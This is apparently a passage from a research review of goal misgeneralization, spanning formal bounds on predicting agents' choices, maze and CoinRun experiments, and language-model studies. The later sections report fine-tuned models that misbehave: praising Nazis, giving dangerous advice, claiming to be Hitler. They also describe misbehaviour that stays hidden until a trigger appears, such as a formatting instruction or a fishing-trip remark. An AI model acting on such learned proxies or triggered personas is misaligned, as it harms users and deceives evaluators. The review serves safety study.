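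For treatment 0, the paper's formula gives −1, which is no improvement. But the formula allows treatment 1's success rate to exceed 100%. Capping the rate at 100% gives −0.89. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that this bound, unlike the one in Theorem 1, isn't tight.

Population data are more useful to the observer of the delivery robot. Suppose the robot can now see the gate, and the owner reports only how often it will be closed in future. The observer can rule out the yard by the same reasoning on days when the gate is closed, provided it is closed on more than 35% of days.

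### Agents with inaccurate beliefs

No real system can be expected to be exactly grounded, so Bellot and colleagues let the agent's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to a chosen amount and look for the worst case. With a total variation distance of 0.1, meaning that the agent may misjudge the probability of any event by up to 0.1, they report lowest gaps of −0.55 and −0.88 in the medical example. They found these figures by sampling distributions at random, which can miss the extremes. Direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9.

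In general, an error of up to δ for each decision lowers the worst-case gap by up to 2δ when the agent observes nothing before deciding. With δ = 0.1, the robot's gap would fall from 0.65 to 0.45, and it would stay positive until δ reached about 0.33.

A similar adjustment covers agents that don't always pick the best option. If an agent reliably notices only differences in expected utility greater than λ, the observer can rule out a decision only when the worst-case gap exceeds λ.

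Knowing the environment's causal structure tightens the bounds. If the observer and the medical AI both knew that blood pressure and recovery had no hidden common cause, they could infer the drug's effect from patients whose Z was already 1. Treatment 1 works for all of those patients and treatment 0 for half, so the AI would choose treatment 1. In Bellot and colleagues' version, this holds only among patients with the same value of some third variable. If nobody knows how the drug affects that variable, the bounds narrow but don't shrink to a single value. Partial transportability uses causal diagrams in the same way to bound a predictor's error.

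### Agents with a proxy goal

The bounds so far assume that the agent pursues the observed utility Y. Suppose the medical AI instead maximizes its own notion of health, Y*. The observer then knows neither the AI's beliefs nor its goal, a difficulty that *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also describes.

If nothing connects Y* to Y, the gap can be anything from −1 to 1. Bellot and colleagues assume that whenever Y is 1 in training, Y* is also 1 with probability at least α, for every treatment and blood pressure. The gap in favour of d is then at least

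α P_d(Y = 1, z) − 1

With α = 0.9, this gives −0.64 for treatment 1 and −0.82 for treatment 0. With α = 0, both are −1.

This bound can never be positive, so it can't rule out a choice by itself. The assumption allows Y* to also be 1 when the patient does badly, so the AI might count a failing treatment as a success. The observer also needs a limit on how often that happens. The table adds such a limit and compares the assumptions in both examples. Each entry is the lowest gap compatible with the data, and only a positive one rules out a choice.

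| What the observer assumes | Robot: road over yard | AI: treatment 1 over 0 | AI: treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, known utility | 0.65 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Beliefs within 0.1 of the truth, known utility | 0.45 | −0.60 | −0.90 |
| Proxy is 1 at least 90% of the time when Y = 1 | −0.24 | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The same, and at most 10% of the time when Y = 0 | 0.49 | −0.46 | −0.82 |
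| Proxy with no known connection to Y | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the fourth row, the observer knows only that the robot's goal usually matches punctual delivery in training. That is enough to rule out the robot choosing the yard after the gate is locked, so predicting a choice doesn't always require identifying the goal.

Friedl and colleagues object that this analysis covers only proxies that remain statistically correlated with the observed utility under shifts. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the medical example requires the correlation only in the training data, and its bounds allow any relationship between Y and Y* in cases that the shift changes.

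But good performance in training doesn't establish even that much correlation. Suppose the medical AI values giving treatment 1, whatever happens to the patient. In training it makes the same choice as an AI that values health. But when it tries treatment 0 and the patient recovers, Y is 1 and Y* is 0, so α is zero for that treatment. On the second drug, its gap in favour of treatment 0 is −1, lower than the −0.82 an observer would have calculated by assuming α = 0.9. Lemma 1 applies to such proxies because it doesn't require the two utilities to give similar scores. The observer can't measure α, since nobody sees Y*.

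Even a perfect correlation in training may not be enough to predict what an agent will choose after a shift. In the corridor game, collecting the coin and reaching the end always coincided in training. A shift that puts the coin in the fourth cell sets Z to a value that had probability zero in training, and the bound is −1. If 1% of training levels had the coin there, the observer still couldn't rule anything out. The bounds are informative about shifts towards conditions that were already common in training. Goal misgeneralization is most worrying in distinguishing environments that were rare or absent in training, and for those environments the training data do not determine what the agent will choose.

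### Beliefs about fairness and harm

The same method can bound what an agent believes about its decisions, though the bounds aren't always informative. Under one definition, an agent considers a decision fair to someone if it believes that the person would have done equally well as a member of another group. By Theorem 5, whatever the agent's behaviour, the difference it believes group membership would make could lie anywhere in a range of width 1 that always includes zero. An observer therefore can't show that the agent considers its decision unfair, or that it considers it roughly fair.

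Theorem 6 concerns harm, the probability that a patient would have done well under a default decision d₀ but does badly under d. This definition implies that the AI's belief about harm must lie between max{0, E_d₀[Y] − E_d[Y]} and min{E_d₀[Y], 1 − E_d[Y]}. The formula printed in the paper instead bounds the probability that the patient would do well under both decisions. For ordinary patients in the medical example, the AI must believe that choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 harms at most 40% of them, and that the reverse choice harms between 20% and 60%.

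### Which assumptions a real system could meet

Approximate grounding is plausible for decisions that a system has made many times with quick, clear feedback. The theorems assume unlimited data, but limited data need not be a serious obstacle. After 100 independent deliveries by each route, the robot's observer would typically misjudge each route's success rate by only three or four percentage points.

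Grounding is much less plausible for decisions a system seldom makes. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that updates its causal beliefs from the results of its own choices, and describes a steady state in which those results never contradict the beliefs behind the choices. A robot that wrongly believes the yard is hopeless will never enter it, so it will never discover its mistake. The observer has the same problem, because ruling out d* requires data on what happened when the agent chose d*. Developers usually won't let a system try a dangerous action in the real world to get this data, though they might in simulation.

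The assumption that agents act on their beliefs also fails in some systems. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) reports on a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, doing tabletop tasks. Under one training method, the model ended 63 of 300 episodes without answering, although it had gathered enough evidence in all 63. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test of the assumption. Researchers ask a language model for the probability of an outcome, then check whether its action still helps to predict the outcome once they account for the stated probability. If it does, the stated belief doesn't capture everything that guided the action. Expected utility is also the wrong description of a system trained never to take certain actions, whatever the benefit.

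Structural causal models of this kind have no feedback loops, and Bellot and colleagues warn that their bounds may be unreliable where feedback matters. The researchers also assume that the agent knows about the shift. An agent that isn't told about the shift and doesn't detect it will probably respond to each input as it did in training, which makes its choices easier to predict but not necessarily safer.

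The conditions are easiest to meet in a narrow system that explores a small set of actions, gets a clear score, and is deployed in an environment that differs from training in one or two known ways. General-purpose agents meet few of them. Their deployments differ from training in many ways, often ones developers don't know in advance, and developers can't directly check how closely an agent's own utility matches the one they rewarded.

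## Experiments with agents trained in simulated worlds

The proofs don't determine which goal an agent acquires when several fit its training equally well. Researchers have studied this question by training agents in small video games where a proxy coincides with the intended goal, then changing the games so that the two differ.

### Moving the coin

The corridor game is a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. A program can generate any number of levels, but it always puts the coin at the far right.

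Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 of these levels before moving the coin. The score on the altered levels is a poor guide to the agent's goal, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent still collected the coin in 59% of the altered levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent's score hardly changed.

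A little variety in training was sometimes enough to change the goal an agent learned. Langosco and colleagues found that misgeneralization fell sharply once 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level learned to find it anywhere in a level. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent needed more variety. It was trained to find cheese in the upper right corner, and it kept relying on location until they scattered the cheese over quite a large area around that corner.

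"Go to the end of the level" could mean moving right or reaching the wall where the coin usually lies. Langosco and colleagues separated these goals by making the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Their agents have an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and is used to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and the coin's visibility did not significantly affect them. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies, and neither proxy was the coin. Even a developer who could read the critic's estimates would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour at the permeable wall.

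Since almost any behaviour is optimal for some utility function, researchers also need a way to tell an agent pursuing the wrong goal from a broken one. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path through a grid. In the first, the agent was heading for a particular square, with occasional random moves. In the second, it was following a fixed rule that depends only on what is directly in front of it. When a path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, it was millions of times more probable under the first explanation than under the second. When a path wandered at random, the probability that the agent had a goal was only about 7%. They generated these paths with a program, so the test works in a clear case, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds.

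### Proxies that help to earn the reward

In CoinRun, reaching the end of the level does not cause the coin to appear. The two coincide only because the program puts the coin there, so they no longer coincide when the coin is moved. Other proxies do cause the reward, and an agent can go wrong by continuing to pursue them when they are no longer useful.

Langosco and colleagues built a maze with keys and chests, in which opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that gathered every key did well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half the keys. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. The researchers suggest that keys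 became a goal partly because they were a more frequent target than opened chests.

This can happen without anyone altering the world, as one of Shah and colleagues' examples shows. Their agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. They trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it in episodes of 200 steps. Later in these longer episodes, it had often destroyed all the monsters, so shields were useless, but it kept collecting them and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour lay between the intended goal and "always prefer shields". An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly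 like one trained on 200.

The 25-step agent had evidence against its proxy, since it had earned points for apples and never for shields. But collecting shields worked well enough in training that acting on this evidence would have made little difference to its score. The agent's success then caused the shift by removing the monsters that had made shields useful.

These experiments break the connection between goal and proxy in different ways, but they also use different games, so they don't show whether agents adopt a proxy more readily when it causes the reward than when it merely accompanies it. Testing that would require two versions of the same game, with the proxy predicting the reward equally well in both but causing it in only one.

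### Choosing between objects never seen together

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. This test used only one pair of objects, so it doesn't establish a general preference for colour over shape.

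Jason Brown and Edward Young looked for such rules in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using many more agents and objects. Each agent saw a small maze as an image and learned to reach an object with a particular colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained eight copies of each agent, one on each of the eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents and made 108 in all. For a later part of the study, they added 190 agents that had trained with a worthless object also in the maze, for a total of 298.

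The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects in a new colour, green, and two new shapes. They placed each pair in 100 mazes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither. An agent trained on a single object, alone in the maze, had never had to choose between two, so every test went beyond its training.

An agent's choices could have been erratic, but they were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

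P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by 1. A's score is therefore 2 higher than C's, and the predicted rate of choosing A over C is 88%. The scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs and tested on the rest, where they correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of pairs, excluding near-ties.

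A trained network's preferences can therefore be roughly as consistent as Halpern and Piermont's method requires, at least between objects in a maze. But consistency doesn't show that an agent values the objects. If an agent headed for whatever looked most like its training object, its choices would also fit one score per object.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, in line with earlier findings about convolutional networks, the kind of image-processing network these agents used. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond had a strong preference for red objects and only a weak one for diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' agent, which followed colour, therefore need not contradict the general pattern. Which feature an agent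 follows depends on the particular shape and colour, and probably on the network and how the game draws its objects.

These experiments estimate the prior in the odds formula for two goals that fit the training data equally well. Here, the prior depends on the network, the images and the training algorithm.

### How earlier training affects later goals

In Brown and Young's experiments, earlier goals persisted after training on new ones. An agent trained to pursue first a blue diamond and then a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, although the second stage hadn't rewarded it for pursuing either.

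When a feature appeared in both stages, the agent's preference for it grew stronger and hindered learning about whatever was new. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, probably because it was already inclined to approach red objects and could earn the new reward without learning much about crosses. The training curves fit this explanation. Performance often dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered, but for some agents it hardly dropped, because the new object had a feature they already pursued.

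As a result, reversing the order of the training stages sometimes changed the agent's final preferences considerably when the two goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they shared none.

Animals show a similar effect, which psychologists call blocking. If a dog has already learned that a bell predicts food, and a light then starts to accompany the bell, the dog learns little about the light. Brown and Young based their model of the agents partly on the Rescorla–Wagner model, a theory of animal learning that predicts blocking.

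Their model, which they call latent policy gradients, describes each agent by ten numbers in place of the 4.8 million parameters of its network. These numbers determine a value for each of the ten features (four colours and six shapes), and an object is worth the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. To predict the result of training, the model simulates it. At each stage it adjusts the ten numbers step by step in whatever direction would make the agent more likely to reach the rewarded object. If a stage runs long enough with no second object in the maze, the result is

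w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ·S w_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

where w contains the ten numbers and φ lists the features of the rewarded object. S is a matrix describing how readily the network learns each feature and how learning about one feature affects the others, and φ·Sw is the object's current value. Training raises or lowers that value until it reaches a target, 1/τ, and then stops. Geometrically, it moves w to the nearest point where the object has the target value.

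A simplified version shows how this produces persistence, blocking and order effects. Suppose learning about one feature doesn't affect the others, every value starts at zero and the target is 1. Each stage then adds the difference between the object's current value and 1, divided between colour and shape according to how easily the network learns each. Brown and Young estimated strengths of about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, which give the following values.

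| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.29 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.56 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Only 0.44 remains to be learned, and crosses get about two thirds of it. Diamonds keep their value because nothing in the second stage changes it. This agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross even though its most recent training was on crosses. If the stages were reversed, it would choose the blue cross.

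The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. According to the fitted matrix, training on diamonds makes circles more attractive, presumably because the two look alike at 16 × 16 pixels. Training on crosses makes rings less attractive.

### How well the model predicts new agents

The model has 57 adjustable constants, which are the same for every agent. Brown and Young fitted them to agents with some training histories, then used the model to predict the choices of agents with different histories. The table shows the average error, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted choice frequencies match the observed ones exactly.

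| Model | Error on histories held back at random | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only single-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| The same, but ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| The same, but using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| All three outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The right-hand column is the harder test, because the model had never been fitted to an agent with two goals. By this measure, its predictions were still about twice as good as guessing, and clearly better than those of a model that considered only the last stage. Knowing the order of the stages helped much less than knowing what they were. Order effects are real but account for a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not fully describe these effects.

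No model of this type could eliminate all of the remaining error. Even scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices, which takes 7,152 numbers, left an error of 0.092. When fitted to all the data, latent policy gradients closed about 78% of the gap between guessing and that limit. The method identified the more frequently reached object in 88% of clear cases, or 79% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

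Lemma 1 allows a training method to produce any agent that is optimal in training, but in these experiments the training history could be used to predict which of those agents it produced. However, Brown and Young used one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once, so they couldn't measure how much chance affects an agent's preferences. Using the model also requires a list of the features that might matter and the choices of many similar agents, and a developer with a single large system would have neither.

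### Searching for levels where the agent fails

Another approach is to change which goal is rewarded in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent trained to maximize its average reward may pursue a proxy goal if levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare enough, whereas a tight limit on the agent's worst-case regret rules this out. Their experiments tested how well practical training methods prevent agents from pursuing the proxy.

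The researchers built three maze games for a mouse, based on Langosco and colleagues' designs. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The third has keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of training levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, and also trained agents on no such levels and on only such levels. In the cheese games, this varies the weight in a mixture of interventions. With a small probability, the cheese's position is independent of the corner or dish, and otherwise the cheese is in the corner or on the dish.

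Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed distribution. If 1 in 100,000 levels were distinguishing, a full training run of 1.6 million levels in the corner game would contain only about 16 of them. To learn the intended behaviour, agents needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10% of training levels in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well in ordinary levels and pursued the proxy skilfully in distinguishing ones, so they did not fail from a lack of skill.

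Worst-case training adds an adversary, a program that selects levels in which the agent's regret is high. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. The adversary selects for high regret rather than low scores because in some mazes walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and every policy scores zero. An adversary that selected for low scores could choose only those mazes, which would teach the mouse nothing. Selecting for high regret avoids them, since their regret is zero when no policy could have done better.

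Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two kinds of adversary. One replays the sampled levels with the highest estimated regret. The other also makes edited copies of those levels. In the corner game, both prevented misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed at that share. When given the exact regret of each level, the editing adversary worked well in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

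Computing exact regret requires solving every level, which is practical only in very simple games. The alternative was to estimate regret by subtracting the agent's current score in a level from its best score so far in that level. This estimate is too low if the agent has never played the level well. For example, if the best possible score is 2.9, the agent's best so far is 1.2 and its current score is 1.1, the estimated regret is 0.1 but the true regret is 1.8. In the key game, agents seldom achieve a high score by luck in levels with few chests, so the estimates misled the editing adversary, which did worse there than ordinary training.

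The adversary must also be able to find distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, it could change the walls but could not move the cheese away from the corner, so it failed when none of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the researchers let it move the cheese, it prevented misgeneralization even without such levels. The agents were not always fully robust, though. When the researchers tested them with the cheese in each of 122 places in one maze, some agents failed to collect it in certain places.

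Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train in the distinguishing levels they find and that the reward there is correct. Neither assumption requires knowing the proxy in advance, which is a considerable advantage. But developers of real systems may be unable to simulate the situations that matter, and their rewards are most likely to be wrong in unusual cases. If an evaluator rewarded the mouse for reaching an empty corner, the adversary would find levels where the mouse went to the cheese instead, and training on them would teach it not to.

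### Asking for help

If developers can't train in the new situations, an agent might instead recognize that a situation is unfamiliar and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent on levels with the coin always at the end, and a mentor agent on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels with randomly placed coins, and whenever it asked for help, the mentor chose its next move.

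The experiments tested several rules for when the agent should ask for help. Under some rules, the agent asked when it was unsure which action to take. Others used an anomaly detector, which compared either the image on the screen or the network's internal representation of it with those from training. The agent collected more coins under every rule than it did without help. But no rule did better than asking equally often at random moments, and the rules based on uncertainty did worse.

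Those rules failed because the agent was confident when it should have asked. It seldom asked when it reached the coin in the middle of a level, and usually asked only after it had passed the coin and reached the far wall, where the level should have ended but didn't. An agent that knows how to pursue its proxy has no reason to be uncertain when the proxy and the intended goal diverge.

To find out how well any rule could do, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the altered levels to decide when to ask. The controller that saw the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller that saw only the first agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1% of steps) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It asked mostly near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues infer that the representation doesn't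 include the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, since the representation could include the coin in a form the controller didn't learn to use, but it fits the finding that the coin had no significant effect on the critic's estimates.

It also fits the theory, since the coin isn't upstream of the utility "move right". An agent's own signs of surprise may therefore be a poor safeguard against goal misgeneralization, because an agent that has learned the wrong goal may not represent the object whose movement should surprise it. An agent that learns to represent more of its world might do better. *CoinRun* reports that a method called ACE, which kept learning in the altered levels without rewards, produced an agent that generalized to the coin.

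### Small worlds and visible goals

In all these experiments the candidate goals are visible objects, places or directions, so researchers can separate them by moving a coin or recolouring a shape. Goals such as "be helpful" and "say what the evaluator will approve" cannot be separated this way, because they are not visible on a screen and no one has a complete list of the features that distinguish them. The regularities found in mazes, such as the strength of crosses or the 10% threshold, are therefore facts about particular networks and games.

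The failure rate in these games is also weak evidence of how common goal misgeneralization is elsewhere, because researchers designed many of the games to produce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for instance, gave their mouse six copies of the same information about the dish to encourage it to pursue the dish. Shah and colleagues, who designed several of their examples to produce failures, suggest a more informative experiment in which researchers test the agent by varying features of the environment that stayed constant in training, and count how many make it pursue the wrong goal.

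## Evidence from language models

Researchers can ask whether a language model has learned enough about how its environment works to cope when someone changes it, and how a disposition it acquired in one kind of situation carries over to another. They can ask the same two questions about an agent in a maze. Different experiments address each question.

### Predicting, representing and intervening

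Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, point out that researchers use the term "world model" for several things. It can mean a predictor that estimates what comes next, a representation that compresses observations into usable variables, or a causal model. A network could predict well without having a causal model, so it matters which of these a test measures.

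In early studies, such as Li and colleagues' work on Othello, researchers looked for representations of the game state in networks trained on board games. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the state from the network's activations. A probe's success depends on how researchers describe the state. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that describing Othello squares by colour gave different results from describing them relative to the player whose turn it was. A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. Altering the representation, as Li and colleagues did, rules this out, but because it changes the network rather than the game, it doesn't show whether the network would adapt if the rules of Othello changed.

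In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks use the underlying state when they learn something new. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five didn't include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

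Part of this failure is unsurprising. A light planet follows the same path around its sun whatever its mass, so the network could predict positions without representing the planet's mass. Like the rent payments in the fire alarm example, the mass made no difference to the best decision. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the network still didn't find the law when the researchers supplied two forces from each test system, leaving only the effect of distance to work out, or when they tried pairs of bodies with similar masses.

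In Othello, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets that gave each board a random label of 0 or 1. A network that represents the board should give the same label to move sequences that lead to the same board, and often different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for matching identical boards and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello had apparently led the network to merge different boards, especially those with the same legal next moves. That training rewarded only next-move prediction, and the full list of earlier moves was always available as input when a prediction required telling such boards apart.

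The same study also contains evidence that the network had learned something reusable. The transformer trained on Othello was right 96% of the time when judging whether black or white had more tiles, compared with 75% for the untrained one. Training on the game therefore helped a good deal with some new questions about the board, even though the network didn't generalize from random labels as a perfect model of the board would.

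The researchers also ran a small test on three commercial language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and ten force magnitudes, and had to fill in the remaining magnitudes. Most of the results were poor. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so they were testing whether the models would recognize that Newton's law applied, not whether they knew it. Much more capable models have since replaced all three.

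All these experiments changed the task but not the environment, so they are evidence about task shifts. They don't show what a network would predict if someone doubled a sun's mass partway through an orbit.

### Learning about interventions from text

A language model can learn about interventions by reading, despite the causal hierarchy theorem, because text contains many reports of what people did and what happened next, so it isn't purely observational data. A model can also learn from text how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents only to imitate an expert who experimented to discover what caused what and then used the result. In new environments, the agents could discover and exploit causal links that had never appeared in their training data. A language model trained only to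 predict text could also apply such strategies to new cases when its prompt included a few worked examples with explanations. These experiments test behaviour more directly than the board-game studies do. They show that a model can find out about a cause by intervening, which is different from already having a causal model of the environment.

Learning from other people's actions works only if those actions vary enough. Suppose two cars always set off together when a light turns green. A network trained on this may treat one car's movement as the cause of the other's. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, studied this problem in small simulated worlds where several agents had to coordinate. They mixed random actions into the experts' demonstrations and trained networks to predict what would happen next. With more random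 actions, the networks better predicted the results of unfamiliar behaviour, and errors under hostile policies fell by up to a factor of about 100. Across 1,240 trained models, the accuracy of the causal graph built into a network made no difference for a given share of random actions, though a graph did help when agents saw only part of the scene. The study tested prediction under intervention, but its networks were not language models.

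None of these studies measures regret over anything like the set of interventions that Richens and Everitt's theorem requires. Developers also disclose little about the training data of their commercial models, so an outside tester often can't tell whether that data already covered a given intervention. We therefore can't yet use the theorem to infer what any particular language model must have learned.

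### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. The model then sometimes misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The rate of misbehavior depends heavily on the questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) cites the original figures as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance.

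Two control datasets did not produce broad misalignment in the original tests. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it wrote the same insecure code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Since the insecure code was the same with and without that purpose, the difference in results must have come from the requests. Betley and colleagues argued that giving insecure code to a user without telling them implies bad intentions, while writing it for a teacher doesn't.

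As in the corridor game, two rules fit the training equally well: "write insecure code when asked for code" and "act against the user's interests". Which rule the model learns depends on what its earlier training and the fine-tuning method make easy to learn. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn just the narrow rule, but that the general rule is measurably more stable and more efficient. In a survey registered before the results came out, experts did not predict the effect.

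*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an update from the same project, describes models that give bad medical advice but answer other questions normally. To get this narrow behaviour, the researchers had to add a training penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside medicine. The penalty in effect added distinguishing environments, since a generally harmful model and one that is harmful only about medicine behave differently on non-medical questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied only the learning schedule to try to reach a better-aligned solution. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They also found that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, which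 suggests that the model's earlier training partly determines where the misbehaviour appears.

Nadaf looked for traces of earlier training in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read identical responses twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in its activations gave a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. This is good evidence that the model already contained something like a reckless character before fine-tuning. But removing the directions also stopped the model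 from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment didn't separate the character from that behaviour.

Nadaf also failed to reproduce the effect of the teaching control in this model's answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the code for teaching. Only the first step of training produced a difference in the expected direction, and it was small. The stated purpose of the code may therefore matter less in smaller models than in GPT-4o.

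### Misbehaviour that depends on the context

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only confine it to certain situations. They asked fine-tuned models the usual questions, then repeated the questions with features of the training data added. For models trained on insecure code, one such feature was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. For models trained on code for teaching, it was a remark about preparing materials for a class.

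| Fine-tuning | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With features of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Secure code | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | near 0% |

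The first two rows are the most worrying, because developers who mix a little bad data into a lot of good data would see almost nothing wrong in a standard test. Further training on harmless chats worked much better, though not perfectly. In GPT-4.1, the teaching control was safe only without the reminder, but in GPT-4o the reminder raised the rate to just 0.3%.

The triggers can be ordinary. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

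A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, in the hope that the model won't learn it as a general habit. The researchers tried this with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and a dataset that had made GPT-4.1 claim to be Hitler 31% of the time when users asked its name in a particular format. After training, most of the models seldom or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but did so almost every time with it. Some also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The effect was weaker when a model learned from its own responses, or when the training data included written reasoning.

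Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", characters that appear only in certain contexts. If so, training may have selected several characters rather than one, and a test reveals only the one its questions evoke.

### How much models and measurements vary

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour they computed

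Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

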